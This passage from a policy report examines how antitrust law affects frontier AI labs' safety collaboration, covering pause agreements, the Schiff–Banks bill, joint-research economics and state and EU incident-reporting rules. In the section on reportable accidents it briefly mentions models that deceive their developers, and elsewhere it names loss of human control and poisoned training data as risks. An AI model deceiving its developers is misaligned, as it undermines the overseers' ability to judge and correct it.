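Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from working together on safety, even if they would win. He wants the law to allow activities such as sharing accident reports, testing one another's models and pooling computing power.

The hardest case is an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things the Sherman Act forbids. His example is OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. A promise to stop competing might be a unilateral decision, but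 assisting the rival would probably require an agreement.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the agencies for a safe harbour covering both AI safety and AI security. The agencies have not withdrawn their 2014 statement on computer security, but the institute argued that the statement deals with technical data such as threat signatures and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data.

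In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so labs could discuss safety, including a slower pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

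Officials were sceptical of an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking protection from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any lab that had a concern.

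The labs' conduct so far doesn't settle whether the law is holding them back. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged information on threats since 2025 without an exemption. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, they used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this. But a lab may also want to keep unreleased models from its rivals for commercial reasons. In that case, an exemption would remove a legal obstacle but give the lab no reason to share.

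### Safety as a cover

The main objection is that labs could use safety talks to limit competition. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. A threshold that is cheap for large labs to meet but expensive for small ones would raise the small labs' costs, and prices would rise as a result.

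The Supreme Court heard a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent agencies from accepting a loss of competition in return for safety. Others on the panel thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle genuine safety cooperation. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance.

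In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, Roger Alford, a former official in the antitrust division, raises a different concern. He warned that if labs agreed not to deploy safety measures, they could face charges of quality-fixing, which means agreeing not to improve their products. European carmakers did something similar when they met to develop technology that cleans diesel exhaust and assured one another that none would clean it better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

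Such an agreement can raise profits in the research model from the previous section. Suppose two labs decide together how much safety research to do but keep the findings to themselves. Each then does 0.35 units of research, instead of the 0.75 it would do if they decided separately. Each lab's profit rises from 3.94 to 4.24, and the price rises from 5.50 to 5.76.

### Testing the proposals

#### Joint research

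Felstead proposes expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this law, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and a firm that loses a case pays actual damages instead of triple damages. The research model supports the expansion for labs that share their findings. Labs that only coordinate their research budgets could use the protection to do less research, so it should depend on sharing.

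The existing law excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow them for specific dangers, with public, time-limited procedures that officials can review. Such agreements help the public only if the product is harmful enough. In the two-firm market with identical products and m = 10, competing firms produce 6.67 units in total and a cartel produces 5. If outsiders bear all the harm, the cartel's output is better for society only when each unit causes more than 4.17 of harm, which is more than the competitive price of 3.33. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might meet that test, but one that sometimes gives bad advice almost certainly would not.

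#### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would let companies exchange information about serious AI risks, including weapons development, loss of human control, damage to critical infrastructure and theft by hostile states. A company that receives information could use it only for security and would need internal controls to prevent other uses. Senator Schiff's office (2026) says the bill covers exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum.

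The categories fit the theory fairly well, because most of them concern hazards that all labs face. But the bill also covers attempts by hostile states to copy American models, and labs already have a commercial reason to cooperate against foreign competitors. The bill does not require members of an exchange to contribute, so they are still tempted to withhold information.

The bill does not protect exchanges of price or cost information. If labs compete on price, this exclusion is sensible because sharing private costs would hurt both the labs and their customers. If they compete on quantity, the exclusion gives up a gain in total surplus but protects consumers. The list of exclusions omits capacity plans and demand forecasts, but labs would still have to prove that they exchanged this information only for security. This burden of proof resembles Clarke's old suggestion that pooling information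 should count as evidence of collusion unless the firms can explain it.

The bill would also let labs agree to delay a model if they first notify the Justice Department. They would not need its approval, the bill sets no time limit, and the notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller labs might never learn why a product was late. The bill's exclusion of price-fixing and market division covers the part on exchanging information but not the part on delays. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the labs failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the risks overall.

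In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would protect labs that exchange information to coordinate a delay but, unlike the Senate bill, would not protect the agreement to delay.

Congress has not settled the matter. Bloomberg reported that the Senate proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the bill had stalled in the Senate by early November. The 2015 law on sharing computer security information, the model for the AI exemption, was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

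#### Guidance and individual reviews

The Competitive Enterprise Institute relies on a list by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, of conduct that a safe harbour shouldn't protect. It includes agreements on price or output and exchanges of sensitive information that the collaboration doesn't need. The second exclusion is hard to apply to capability evaluations because labs may need detailed results to test a safeguard, and the same results show rivals how far ahead a lab is.

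A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials say whether they would challenge a specific plan. Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance. But it suits the economics better, because officials can ask how the labs compete and what each would learn from the others, which a rule based on market share can't take into account. However, a review that takes months would be too slow to help with a newly discovered attack.

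### Reports to government

A law that requires a lab to report an accident avoids the antitrust problem, because a lab that obeys it has made no agreement with a competitor. California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) and the European Union's AI Act all require such reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets out the details of that act's reporting requirement.

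| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Deadline | What rivals see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | The other members | None announced | Whatever a member chooses to send |
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | An annual summary without names, from 2027 |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |
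| EU code | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing as a rule |

The definition of a reportable accident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if a model had deceived its developers in that way. The EU code lists serious cyberattacks involving a model, which fits that incident better.

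Mandatory reporting only partly solves the problem of labs refusing to share. The law now requires a lab to report certain accidents whatever its rivals do, but other labs can't act on reports they don't see. In the previous section's hazard example, the labs would behave exactly as before if an authority collected both signals and kept them secret. If it promptly published their average, the link between danger and lower sales would become 11 per cent stronger under quantity competition and 56 per cent stronger under price competition.

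Prompt publication would also solve the price-setting labs' dilemma over disclosure. An authority could warn the other labs within days, without naming the lab that had the accident. California's annual summary is much less useful, because a lab could go on making the same mistake for a year, and a count of accidents doesn't explain how to prevent one.

An authority could also use the reports to charge labs for the harm they cause. Suppose two labs compete by choosing how much to sell and bear only a tenth of that harm, and the authority charges them for the rest, using its best estimate from both reports. Each lab can then infer from the charge how dangerous the product seems, and sales respond to the danger ten times as strongly as they would if the labs only pooled their signals. None of these laws provides for such a charge, although the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict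 or withdraw a model.

Labs still have a reason to play down the danger when they report to a government. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations, which makes it riskier to hide an accident. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the size at which the strictest duties begin.

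A federal draft law released in June 2026 would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, allow fines of up to $1 million a day, and suspend state laws on AI model development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, was reworking the proposal to require more incident reporting and override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

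Senator Mark Warner's bill would instead create a voluntary reporting system (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A lab gains little from reporting its own accidents and may suffer for it, so the system could collect mainly accidents that others already know about. Protecting those who report might help. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who use it can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. This protects individuals, however, and a lab's engineers might need protection more than the lab does.
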